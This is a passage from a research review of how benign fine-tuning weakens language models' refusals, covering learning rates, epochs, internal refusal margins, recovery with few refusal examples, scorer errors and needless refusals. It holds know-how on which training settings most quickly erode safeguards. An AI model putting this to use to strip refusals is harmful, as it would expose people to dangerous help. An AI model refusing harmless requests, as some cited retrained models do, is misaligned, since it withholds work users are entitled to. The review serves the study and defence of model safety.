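The 25-step collapse in refusals could mean that refusals are unusually fragile, or that the training was strong enough to damage the model generally. General test scores help distinguish these explanations. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples cut the released Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples, the score was 28.0%, barely better than guessing.

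The table below shows losses in safety and knowledge as shares of their starting values, which makes them easier to compare. Safety is measured by the share of HEx-PHI requests answered safely, and knowledge by the part of the MMLU score above 25%. Both columns are calculated from Guo and colleagues' results for the released models.

| Run | Share of safe answers lost | Share of above-chance MMLU score lost |
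|---|---|---|
| Llama, full, 100 examples | 74% | 31% |
| Llama, full, 5,000 | 69% | 93% |
| Llama, LoRA, 5,000 | 41% | 8% |
| Qwen, full, 100 | 61% | 9% |
| Qwen, full, 5,000 | 55% | 48% |
| Qwen, LoRA, 5,000 | 2% | 5% |

Llama's full fine-tuning run destroyed almost a third of the model's measured knowledge in 25 steps, which is too strong for most purposes, so the result is poor evidence about what careful fine-tuning would do. It fits Kim and colleagues' view that badly chosen training settings, such as a high learning rate, cause much of the refusal loss. Qi and colleagues' Alpaca run also fits this view. It used a lower learning rate and a much larger batch, and did far less damage even though its cumulative learning rate was about six times as high. But they tested Llama-2 and used a stricter definition of failure, so this comparison is only suggestive.

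Excessive training can't fully explain the loss of refusals. Qwen lost 61% of its safe answers in 25 steps while keeping 91% of its above-chance MMLU score. With 5,000 examples and LoRA, Llama lost 41% of its safe answers and only 8% of that score. Refusals are probably more fragile than general knowledge, and the strong settings probably made the early drop larger. This too is an inference, because Guo and colleagues didn't repeat the 25-step run at lower learning rates.

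They compared refusal with other abilities that they had trained in a similar way. They first fine-tuned Llama on SciQ, a set of science questions, and then on 100 Alpaca examples. SciQ accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. Both drops are much smaller than the loss of refusals. But the released Llama model already scored 92.6% on SciQ, so the SciQ training had added nothing, and the comparison is between refusals and knowledge from pretraining. Such knowledge may be harder to remove than any behavior that fine-tuning adds.

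### What changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognize harmful requests but disrupts the late processing that turns this recognition into a refusal. They call this a routing failure. Their evidence comes from the model's weights, its internal signals and experiments that transplant those signals between models.

To study the weights, they calculated how sensitive refusals are to small changes. For each harmful prompt *x*, they took the gradient *g* of the log-probability of a refusal and combined the gradients into a Fisher matrix *F*. Near the original weights, this matrix predicts how far a weight change Δθ will shift the model's refusal behavior:

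$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^{\top}, \qquad\qquad \text{shift} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

The largest eigenvalue of *F*, called sharpness, measures sensitivity in the worst direction. For refusals, a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity, more so than for science questions. Extra refusal training lowered sharpness by roughly a factor of 100 across most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's weight matrices, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

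Sharpness may be more a symptom of refusal loss than a cause. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. If *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.25, this derivative rises from 0.01 to 0.75. Sharpness depends on squared gradients, so it tends to rise whenever refusals become less likely, whatever the cause. This is an inference from the formula. It would explain why refusal training flattened the geometry, but not why the later rise was confined to the last layers.

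The evidence from internal signals is more direct. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the internal state after any layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. Guo and colleagues applied it just before the first word of the answer and computed a refusal margin at each layer ℓ:

$$m_\ell(x) = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(x)_t \; - \; \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(x)_t$$

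Here *z* is a token's score, *R* is a set of tokens that begin refusals, and *C* is a set of tokens that begin compliant answers. In the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals, the refusal score grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive.

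Consistent with this, *DataShield* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups in Llama3-8B's internal states after benign fine-tuning. But Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that models that had never had refusal training separated the two kinds of prompt almost as well, so the separation doesn't prove that refusal training survived.

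Next, Guo and colleagues used activation patching to test which layers control the outcome. They ran the same harmful prompt through the model before and after benign fine-tuning, copied the earlier model's state at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the remaining layers run. The effect is the share of the lost margin that returns:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m^{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m^{\text{original}} - m^{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

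The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the final layer. Copying the fine-tuned model's final state into the original model did the opposite, making the margin negative.

The 96.9% figure is weak evidence of where the damage began. Only a normalization and the conversion to token scores follow the final layer, so a transplant there replaces nearly everything that determines the next token and would restore almost the whole margin even if the damage had begun much earlier. The smaller effects at earlier layers are better evidence, since they suggest that the fine-tuned late layers can push a restored state back toward compliance. But these transplants changed the state at only one token position. When Lee and colleagues replaced the whole state at a middle layer for every token, refusal returned in models that harmful data had damaged, so repairs may also work at earlier layers.

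### How easily refusal returns

If fine-tuning has only disrupted refusals, a little training should restore them. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on ten refusal examples reduced the attack success rate to 0% after a 100-example Alpaca run, and 50 were enough after a 5,000-example run. With the recovery settings they list, ten examples take about ten steps at a learning rate of 1e-5.

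They also forced the answer to begin with words such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, this lowered ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. Almost any model would naturally continue an apology with a refusal, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the original refusal training survived. The difference between the two versions is stronger evidence, because it suggests that some effect of the larger amount of refusal training remained.

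Zhang and colleagues needed only one refusal example, which they chose from 256 candidates and repeated for ten epochs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced ASR after SAMSum training from 30.9% to 0% and left the summarization score at 71.3. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ASR fell from 33.9% to 10.3%, slightly below the 12.1% it had before any fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient from one general refusal example overlaps heavily with the average gradient from many, with scores of 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. One example therefore pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as a whole safety dataset. This explanation doesn't require any stored refusals. The quick effects of refusal-only training suggest that refusal may also be easy to teach from scratch. Giving the same ten examples to a model with no earlier refusal training would help distinguish relearning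 from recovery, but neither team reports this test.

An ASR of 0% can also hide the needless refusals that refusal-only training tends to cause. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that models trained on about 700 refusals declined 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 19% to 99% of harmless ones. Guo and colleagues didn't measure false refusals after recovery. Their models' scores on general tests mostly held steady. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, BoolQ accuracy fell during recovery by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 points for Qwen in the versions with 10,000 extra refusals.

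Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 7.15 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, before Zhang and colleagues applied their one-example recovery method and 7.16 afterward. A model that refused everything could not have kept that score, but MT-Bench doesn't test harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

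## What further epochs do to refusal

Harmful answers often become more common in the first epoch or two, and then their measured rate levels off or falls. Most experiments that varied the number of epochs don't show refusals declining with every epoch, even though each one adds weight updates and nothing in the training loss protects refusals. It is harder to tell whether refusals return in later epochs or the model just gets worse at writing answers that count as harmful.

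### Early comparisons

Qi and colleagues repeated their Alpaca fine-tuning with three and five epochs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received the worst harmfulness score on 31.8% of the 330 test requests after one epoch, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. For Llama-2-7b-Chat the figures were 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%. Even after five epochs, both models stayed far above their rates before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5's decline from one epoch to five is about 2.5 standard errors, which is probably more than sampling noise. Llama-2's decline from three epochs to five is only 1.3 standard errors, so it could be noise.

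Qi and colleagues suggest that overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on other tasks, also makes the model less competent at carrying out harmful requests. Their scoring would count this as an improvement in safety, because the judge, GPT-4, gives the worst score only to answers that fully carry out the harmful request. A clumsy or incomplete answer scores better even though the model hasn't refused. One epoch on Alpaca cut GPT-3.5's MT-Bench score from 8.00 to 6.68, but they report no MT-Bench scores after three or five epochs, so their explanation remains a guess.

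Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B for different numbers of epochs on PIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. With the questions in a plain format, more epochs raised task accuracy and left ASR about the same. When they rewrote the questions as varied free-form instructions, ASR was much higher in their main runs, at 64% on one set of harmful requests and 75% on another. With this format, more epochs significantly lowered both accuracy and ASR. This looks more like the model losing ability than starting to refuse again, although they suggest that the variability of the rewritten questions may be responsible.

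In the benign control runs of *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), harmfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B stayed low and fairly uniform over five epochs at each of five learning rates.

### A rise and then a fall

In a much broader test, Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on five datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, BoolQ, Science10k (science questions with written reasoning) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions).

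For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, using rank 16 or 64 and placing adapters on either all the linear layers or only two attention matrices. That makes 80 runs of five epochs each. Every run used the same learning rate schedule, rising to 2e-4 over the first 5% of steps and then falling linearly toward zero.

After each epoch, they tested the model on 1,840 harmful prompts: the 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 from the BeaverTails evaluation set, 500 plainly malicious ones from the larger BeaverTails test set, and 200 from XSTest. Their main measure is the harmfulness rate, the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 flags as unsafe.

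The harmfulness rate generally rose in the first and second epochs and then declined. Only Llama-3.2-1B ended with a higher average rate than it started with. Both 8B models finished close to their starting rates, and Qwen3-4B finished lower on average. Accuracy on the training task kept rising for nearly all models and datasets, and was usually highest after the last epoch. Practitioners who keep the most accurate checkpoint will therefore usually keep one from after harmfulness peaked.

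The table shows results, in percent, for two of the datasets. For each model, Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest task accuracy across all epochs and LoRA settings.

| Model | Harmfulness before | GSM8K accuracy | Harmfulness after GSM8K | ARC accuracy | Harmfulness after ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 9.7 → 35.8 | 11.2 | 19.3 → 68.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 45.9 → 68.5 | 6.9 | 76.4 → 85.6 | 6.5 |
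| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 57.7 → 72.8 | 8.5 | 78.2 → 86.9 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 44.4 → 76.8 | 7.0 | 86.4 → 91.0 | 35.8 |

After GSM8K training, three of the four models ended within 2 points of where they began. The rises of 1.8 points in the two Llama models are about two standard errors, and Qwen3-8B's rise of 0.2 points is well within the noise. The spread that Vishnubhotla and colleagues plot around their curves comes from different LoRA settings, not repeated seeds, so it is unknown how much these numbers would vary in a second run. The accuracy gains may also overstate how much mathematics the models learned, because fine-tuning teaches the answer format as well as the skill, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that slight differences in format can lower measured accuracy.

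### Incoherent answers

On ARC, the harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% in Qwen3-8B. These figures overstate any increase in the models' willingness to help criminals, because Llama Guard 3 marked many short, useless replies as unsafe. An ARC answer is a single letter and a BoolQ answer is one word, and models trained on them began to answer free-form questions in the same way. For example, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" when asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a killing.

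To find such checkpoints, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the perplexity of the answers under GPT-2, a small older language model. For an answer of *T* tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

where *q* is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each token. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable and scores low, while broken text scores high. Among the Qwen3-4B checkpoints, the harmfulness rate rose with perplexity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard was mistaking a lack of ability for a lack of safety, and they recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score.

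A perplexity check measures only how predictable the text is, so it can miss a fluent reply that ignores the question. Giving the judge more labels may work better. The judge in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has separate categories for gibberish and for gibberish with harmful elements. Other labels may also be useful, since *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models also go off topic, answer in the format of their training task, or open with a refusal and then comply.

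### Different scorers and different prompts

Incoherence is less of a problem after training on Alpaca, whose answers are ordinary text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore used the Alpaca checkpoints to compare Llama Guard with SORRY-Bench's Mistral classifier, which detects whether the model complied. Compliance rates were generally higher than Llama Guard's harmfulness rates, because an answer can address a harmful request without containing anything dangerous. The two measures agreed better for larger models. For Llama-3.2-1B, they often moved in opposite directions. From the first epoch to the fifth, its harmfulness rate fell, which looks like a recovery, but its compliance rate rose overall, which indicates a further loss of refusals.

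Fraser and colleagues used the SORRY-Bench classifier, which may partly explain why they saw no recovery in later epochs. Three of them also worked on this study.

Fraser and colleagues also trained with a much lower cumulative learning rate. With a batch size of 16, Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Alpaca runs pass the total for Fraser and colleagues' five epochs after about 215 steps, roughly a quarter of the way through the first epoch. Fraser and colleagues may therefore have seen only the rising part of the curve, though this is an inference. Their starting models may also have lacked a chat model's refusal training.

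Whether a model ends up safer than it started can also depend on the test prompts. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Alpaca, GSM8K or Science10k, its harmfulness rate fell over the epochs on all four sets of prompts. But after GSM8K training, its final rate was well below the starting rate on SORRY-Bench and above it on the 500 malicious BeaverTails prompts. SORRY-Bench includes many milder requests, such as those for legal advice, so a decline there could hide a lasting increase on the requests that matter most. The malicious set has a weakness too, because GPT-4o selected its prompts by judging the user's intent, and a manual check of 100 of its labels agreed with only 78.

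### One, three and five epochs in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues trained separate models for one and three epochs, and a few for five. They wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English with the help of Gemini 2.5 Flash, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, ranging from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used three seeds for each combination of model and language.

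They then ran SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of the training data, using translated prompts that native speakers had checked. For the non-English tests, a translation model put the answers into English before the SORRY-Bench classifier scored them.

In the English tests, compliance after three epochs was often about the same as after one, so most of the change had happened in the first epoch. The size and direction of that change varied widely between models. One epoch of English data raised compliance from 30.2% to 65.5% in Gemma-3-1B and from 34.5% to 38.4% in Llama-3.2-1B, but lowered it from 83.2% to 69.8% in Qwen3-0.6B.

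In the other languages, three epochs sometimes led to less compliance than one, most clearly in Qwen3-0.6B. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that longer training had damaged the model's abilities. Qwen3-0.6B showed signs of this even after one epoch. Its compliance with harmful requests in Hindi fell from 42.3% to 4.8% after training on Hindi data, and after fine-tuning it also answered fewer harmless requests in English.

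After five epochs, compliance frequently fell to zero, which Hawkins and colleagues also attribute to collapse. The models' original behavior supports this explanation, because all three models above complied with at least 30% of the English requests before fine-tuning. Returning to that behavior would not bring compliance near zero.

### Why the curves flatten or fall

At least five explanations are possible: the model may lose its most fragile refusals early, the learning rate may become too small to do more damage, the model may lose the ability to give harmful answers, the scorer may be wrong, or refusals may really return. All five can occur in the same run.

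**Early saturation.** If fine-tuning quickly removes the refusals that are easiest to lose, later epochs have less left to remove. This fits the flat English scores in the multilingual study. It also fits Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs on Llama, where ASR was about as high after 25 steps as after 1,250. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* gives a limit on forgetting that shrinks as the loss falls, which is also consistent with this.

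Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that refusals are easy to overwrite because they follow a narrow pattern. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", and a model can learn a fixed refusal in about 100 steps, as fast as it learns an unrelated fixed sentence.

The paper's results support this only modestly. In Mistral-7B, later benign training raised the rate of harmful answers from 24% to 87% when the model had learned fixed refusals, and from 11% to 70% when it had learned refusals tailored to each request. The model with tailored refusals was safer both before and after this training, but its rate of harmful answers rose nearly as much.

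One epoch of English training also probably didn't remove every refusal it could, since Gemma-3-1B complied with 65.5% of English requests after English training but 76.8% after Hindi training. Saturation can explain a plateau but not a fall, so it can't account for the curves in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study.

The damage may continue even after the curve flattens. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning quickly suppressed a behavior, while the internal representations behind it decayed much more slowly, apparently through accumulated noise in the updates. That work isn't about refusal, but if refusal follows the same pattern, later epochs could make it harder to restore even while test scores stay the same.

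The learning rate decays in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, so the five epochs account for about 33%, 29%, 21%, 13% and 4% of the cumulative learning rate. The first two epochs, in which harmfulness rises, contain about 62% of it. The last contains so little that the harmfulness curve would probably flatten there whatever the training data. The multilingual study used a constant learning rate, so decay cannot explain its flat English scores.

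Learning-rate decay might even produce a fall. As the rate drops, random movements in the weights get smaller and the model can settle. This would fit the higher instruction-following score that O'Neill and colleagues measured with decay. In image classifiers, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) reports generally less forgetting with decaying rates than with a constant one. Applying this to refusal is an inference, and the runs by Vishnubhotla and colleagues can't test it because they all share one schedule.

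If this is right, the early checkpoints look worse than a run scheduled to end after one epoch would, because the learning rate was still at 84% of its peak when the first epoch ended.

**Lost ability.** A model that can no longer write useful answers can't usefully help a criminal. Task accuracy rose in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, which rules out a general collapse, at least for GSM8K and Science10k, where the model has to write out its reasoning. The model could still solve equations well but write worse instructions for anything else. In the multilingual study, lost ability most likely explains the zeros after five epochs. It remains possible at three epochs, because the perplexity and harmless-request results cover only models trained for one epoch.

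**Scoring error** clearly distorts the ARC and BoolQ results, mostly by making the models look less safe. It can't easily explain the decline for Llama-3.1-8B after training on the other three datasets, which appears on all four sets of prompts. But Llama Guard scored all four, so an error that depends on the style of the answers could affect them all. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that a change of style alone can make Llama Guard flag more harmless answers. Part of the early rise could therefore also come from scoring error.

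The multilingual study does not use Llama Guard, but it relies on a single classifier and, for languages other than English, on machine translation. Native speakers judged only 74% of the back-translations from Irish and Tagalog accurate, compared with at least 91% for the other languages.

Refusal could really recover without any refusal examples if the model first becomes more compliant in general and later learns to limit its new habits to prompts like those in the training data. Benign fine-tuning seems to leave models able to recognize harmful requests, and *DataShield* reports that it even strengthened their internal harmfulness signal. In *Safety Offset Learning*, some models trained on harmless data built to weaken refusal became more compliant early on but had largely recovered by step 300.

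The multilingual study adds indirect evidence from inside the models. At a layer ℓ about 80% of the way through each model, Hawkins and colleagues averaged the internal state *h* over 44 harmful and 44 harmless prompts and measured how fine-tuning changed the difference:

$$v_\ell = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(h_\ell) - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(h_\ell), \qquad\qquad \text{drift} = v_\ell^{\text{fine-tuned}} - v_\ell^{\text{original}}$$

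In both Llama models, the versions that drifted least showed the largest increases in compliance, and those that drifted more refused more often. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, versions with small drift refused more than the original model, while those with larger drift had compliance rates closer to the original. If drift grows with further epochs, behavior could change sharply at first and then move back. But the comparison is between versions trained in different languages for one epoch, so it doesn't show that any single model follows this path.

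Recovery also can't be the whole explanation, because it could only bring a model back to its starting score. Qwen3-4B fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after GSM8K training, and Llama-3.1-8B ended well below its starting rate on SORRY-Bench. Something else must have lowered those scores, perhaps shorter or less detailed answers.

Measuring the refusal margin after every epoch would help distinguish a recovery in refusal from a loss of ability, because the margin doesn't depend on how well the model can write the rest of a harmful answer. Neither Vishnubhotla and colleagues nor Hawkins and colleagues reports the margin.

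## Learning rate, batch size and weight averaging

In most experiments that varied the learning rate, models lost more of their refusals at higher rates. Batch size has a less consistent effect. Lower learning rates and other mild settings also slow learning, so a model may keep its refusals simply because it has learned less of its new task.

### The first comparison of settings

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch at two learning rates and four batch sizes. The table gives the percentage of answers to their 330 harmful requests that GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness score. This percentage was 0.3% before fine-tuning. The step counts are calculated from the dataset's size.

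| Batch size | Steps | Learning rate 2e-5 | Learning rate 5e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 3,110 | 23.6 | 46.4 |
| 32 | about 1,560 | 20.6 | 37.9 |
| 64 | about 780 | 15.8 | 31.5 |
| 128 | about 390 | 16.1 | 34.2 |

Raising the learning rate from 2e-5 to 5e-5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 multiplied the harmfulness rate by about 1.4. The differences between batch sizes of 64 and 128 are within sampling error. Qi and colleagues conclude that larger learning rates and smaller batch sizes generally do more damage to safety, possibly because the updates are larger and less stable.

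In these runs, the size of each update seems to matter more than the total amount of training. The run with a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 128 had less than a third of the cumulative learning rate (the rate summed over all steps) of the run with 2e-5 and 16, yet its harmfulness rate was 34.2%, against 23.6%. But the table doesn't show how well each model learned from Alpaca, so the safer runs may just have learned less.

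### Gentler settings and more epochs

Kim and colleagues tried to rule out that explanation. They argue that poor training settings, rather than an inherent trade-off between safety and new skills, often cause the loss of refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly, changing the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation steps one at a time. When a setting slowed learning, they trained for more epochs to compensate.

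Their default run used a learning rate of 2e-5 and 8 examples on each of two GPUs, presumably a batch size of 16. They measured ASR by phrase matching on the 520 AdvBench requests. For usefulness, they used MT-Bench, with GPT-4o scoring answers from 1 to 10.

Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation each reduced ASR while MT-Bench scores stayed similar. The results are shown in charts, without a listed value for each setting. The batch size and accumulation sweeps test nearly the same thing, since gradient accumulation makes the effective batch larger.

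The table compares the default run with the best combination they found for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and with a weight-averaging method described below.

| Data | Method | MT-Bench | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | default | 4.46 | 15.96 |
| Dolly | best settings | 4.89 | 4.62 |
| Dolly | weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.70 |
| Alpaca | default | 4.98 | 18.46 |
| Alpaca | best settings | 4.67 | 8.08 |
| Alpaca | weight averaging | 5.38 | 3.08 |

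On Dolly, better settings cut the number of failures from 83 to 24 out of 520. Mixing safety examples into the training data did about as well, with an ASR of 4.81%. The mean harmfulness score from a GPT-4o judge also fell, from 1.59 to 1.34 on a scale from 1 to 5. On Alpaca, the better settings cut ASR by more than half, but the MT-Bench score also fell slightly.

Kim and colleagues also suggest why Qi and colleagues earlier found that extra epochs make little difference. They write that at a learning rate of 5e-5, the model diverges early, so ASR is high from the start and stays high. At a lower rate, the model can settle into a region where it is both safe and useful.

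Their chart compares learning rates of 2e-5 and 5e-5 over one to ten epochs. They report that ASR fell from 15.56% to 8.56% when they reduced the learning rate, with an MT-Bench score of about 3.9. They don't make clear whether this is the difference between the two rates or a fall over the epochs at 2e-5. The second reading is more likely, because 15.56% is close to the 15.96% of the default run, which used 2e-5. In that case, it is another example of ASR falling in later epochs, and either a loss of ability or a recovery of refusals could explain it. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 520, so the figures may be averages or misprints.

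To explain why large updates do more harm, Kim and colleagues borrow the idea of a safety basin, a region around the original weights within which the model still refuses. They found that the loss surface around the original Llama-2 weights was narrower and steeper for harmful prompts than for benign ones. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, where the usefulness score was declining only slowly. Fine-tuned models whose weights had moved farther also tended to have a higher ASR.

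### Averaging the weights

If refusals survive only near the original weights, averaging might keep the model closer to them. Kim and colleagues use an exponential moving average (EMA), a second copy of the weights that follows the trained copy with a delay. It starts at the original weights, and after each optimizer step they update it by

$$\theta_{\text{EMA}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

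Here η is the share of the old average that remains after each update, not the learning rate. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and training moves it to 1.10 and then 1.20. With η = 0.25, the average becomes

$$0.25 \times 1.00 + 0.75 \times 1.10 = 1.075, \qquad 0.25 \times 1.075 + 0.75 \times 1.20 \approx 1.169$$

With this method, ASR was about 3% on both datasets. On Dolly, ASR depended strongly on η. It was 10.19% at η = 0.01, 2.70% at 0.25 and 0% at 0.4, but at 0.4 the MT-Bench score dropped to 3.29. Kim and colleagues consider 0.25 the best compromise, although they give the value as 0.1 elsewhere in the paper.

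The formula doesn't explain why this works. In the example, η is 0.25, so the original weights make up only 6% of the average after two steps and less than a millionth after ten. One epoch on Dolly takes about 900 steps. By then the average is almost identical to the latest weights, so a model using either should refuse about as often. For the original weights to still make up 40% of the average after 900 steps, η would have to be about 0.999.

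The method as run may therefore differ from the formula. Updating the average every five steps instead of every step raised ASR from 2.70% to 12.12%, which also suggests that the averaged weights were fed back into training. If each step pulled the model a quarter of the way back to its original weights, it could never move farther from them than the length of about three updates. That would preserve refusals very well but leave little room for learning. This is an inference, and the published description is not detailed enough to confirm it or rule it out.

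Kim and colleagues found clearer support for averaging in a simpler experiment, where they mixed the original weights into an already fine-tuned model. When they weighted the two equally, ASR apparently fell below 3% and the usefulness score stayed fairly steady.

Averaging doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* tested WiSE-FT, which also averages original and fine-tuned weights, on models that were learning facts about fictional authors. Qwen3-4B lost an average of 15.7 points on four general tests with WiSE-FT and 9.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the new facts was nearly equal, at 82.5% with WiSE-FT and 83.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. The experimenters chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task, which may have favored stronger training before the averaging. None of the four tests measures refusal.

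### How much of the loss comes from poor settings?

The improvement from about 16% to 5% depends on the starting point. That starting figure, 15.96%, is close to the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues reported, but the two come from different training data, harmful requests and scorers. Kim and colleagues say their default settings match the earlier study's, but that study used a batch size of 128.

Qi and colleagues also tested their Alpaca model on AdvBench with phrase matching, which allows a closer comparison, and found an ASR of 5.2%. Kim and colleagues' default Alpaca model had an ASR of 18.46% and their tuned one 8.08%, so the tuned model was no safer than one trained three years ago with the officially recommended settings. The comparison is rough because the phrase lists and system prompts may differ. It supports the view that settings matter a great deal, but it also suggests that an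 unusually harsh default caused much of the damage that tuning repaired.

The low figures are also partly due to the test. The same Alpaca model that scored 5.2% on AdvBench got the worst harmfulness score on 16.1% of the other 330 requests. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so an answer that greeted the user and then explained how to commit a crime could count as safe. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests written to get around refusals, tuning lowered ASR only from 57.5% to 48.9% when a language model judged the answers.

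The main sweeps used one small model and one from 2023. The results for two other models, also trained on Dolly, are less reassuring. The table's last column is the score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, where higher is better.

| Model | Method | AdvBench ASR (%) | WildJailbreak ASR (%) | Harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | default | 15.96 | 57.50 | 80.48 |
| Llama-2 7B | best settings | 4.62 | 48.85 | 74.76 |
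| Qwen2.5 3B | default | 63.46 | 83.10 | 88.57 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | best settings | 13.27 | 66.70 | 80.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | weight averaging | 3.08 | 70.55 | 87.62 |
| Phi-3 3B | default | 49.04 | 79.95 | 82.86 |
| Phi-3 3B | best settings | 18.27 | 65.65 | 77.62 |
| Phi-3 3B | weight averaging | 1.54 | 49.35 | 78.57 |

Tuning helped Qwen and Phi a lot, but both still failed on more than one in eight of the blunt AdvBench requests. All three tuned models also scored 5 to 9 points lower on harmless prompts. The percentages are consistent with a set of 210 prompts, so a 5-point drop in one model could be chance, but a drop in all three probably isn't. Some of the apparent safety may therefore be general reluctance to answer. Averaging mostly avoided this drop in Llama and Qwen, although Qwen still answered 70.55% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests.

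The choice of dataset mattered more than any setting. With 15,000 ORCA examples and the default settings, ASR was 0.0% and the MT-Bench score was 4.83. Kim and colleagues suggest that ORCA is safer because it resembles safety data more closely, but the similarity scores they computed were very low for all three datasets (0.013 for ORCA, 0.005 for Alpaca and 0.002 for Dolly). They acknowledge that similarity alone is unlikely to explain the result.

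Another possibility is that ORCA contains some refusals, in which case this wouldn't be benign fine-tuning as defined here. Qi and colleagues removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly before training. Kim and colleagues describe how they sampled ORCA but mention no such filtering. Even a few refusals in the training data can make the fine-tuned model less harmful. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%.

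Fraser and colleagues found stronger evidence that data matter independently of settings when they trained a model on its own answers to Dolly questions. The model was safer after one epoch than before training, and further training left it only slightly less safe than at the start.

The evidence on LoRA is also mixed. Kim and colleagues found an ASR of 3.72% on AdvBench after LoRA training on Dolly, lower than with their best settings for full fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found a higher harmfulness rate on Alpaca with LoRA (25.2%) than with full fine-tuning (16.1%). Their LoRA run used a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 1e-4. Full fine-tuning with the same batch size gave a similar rate of 23.6%, so batch size may account for much of the gap.

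### Comparing runs at equal task performance

A model trained at a learning rate of zero keeps all its refusals and learns nothing. Every reduction in the learning rate goes some way toward that extreme, so comparing two runs after equal numbers of steps favors the slower learner. A fairer method is to decide how good the model has to be at its new task, and then look for the safest settings that get it there:

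$$\text{choose settings } \lambda \text{ to minimize } \text{ASR}(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{task accuracy}(\lambda) \ge a$$

where *a* is the accuracy the user needs. The numbers of steps and epochs can then differ between runs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues make a similar case for tying fine-tuning experiments to a specific capability goal. They point out that Alpaca has no standard measure of success, which makes it a poor choice for this purpose.

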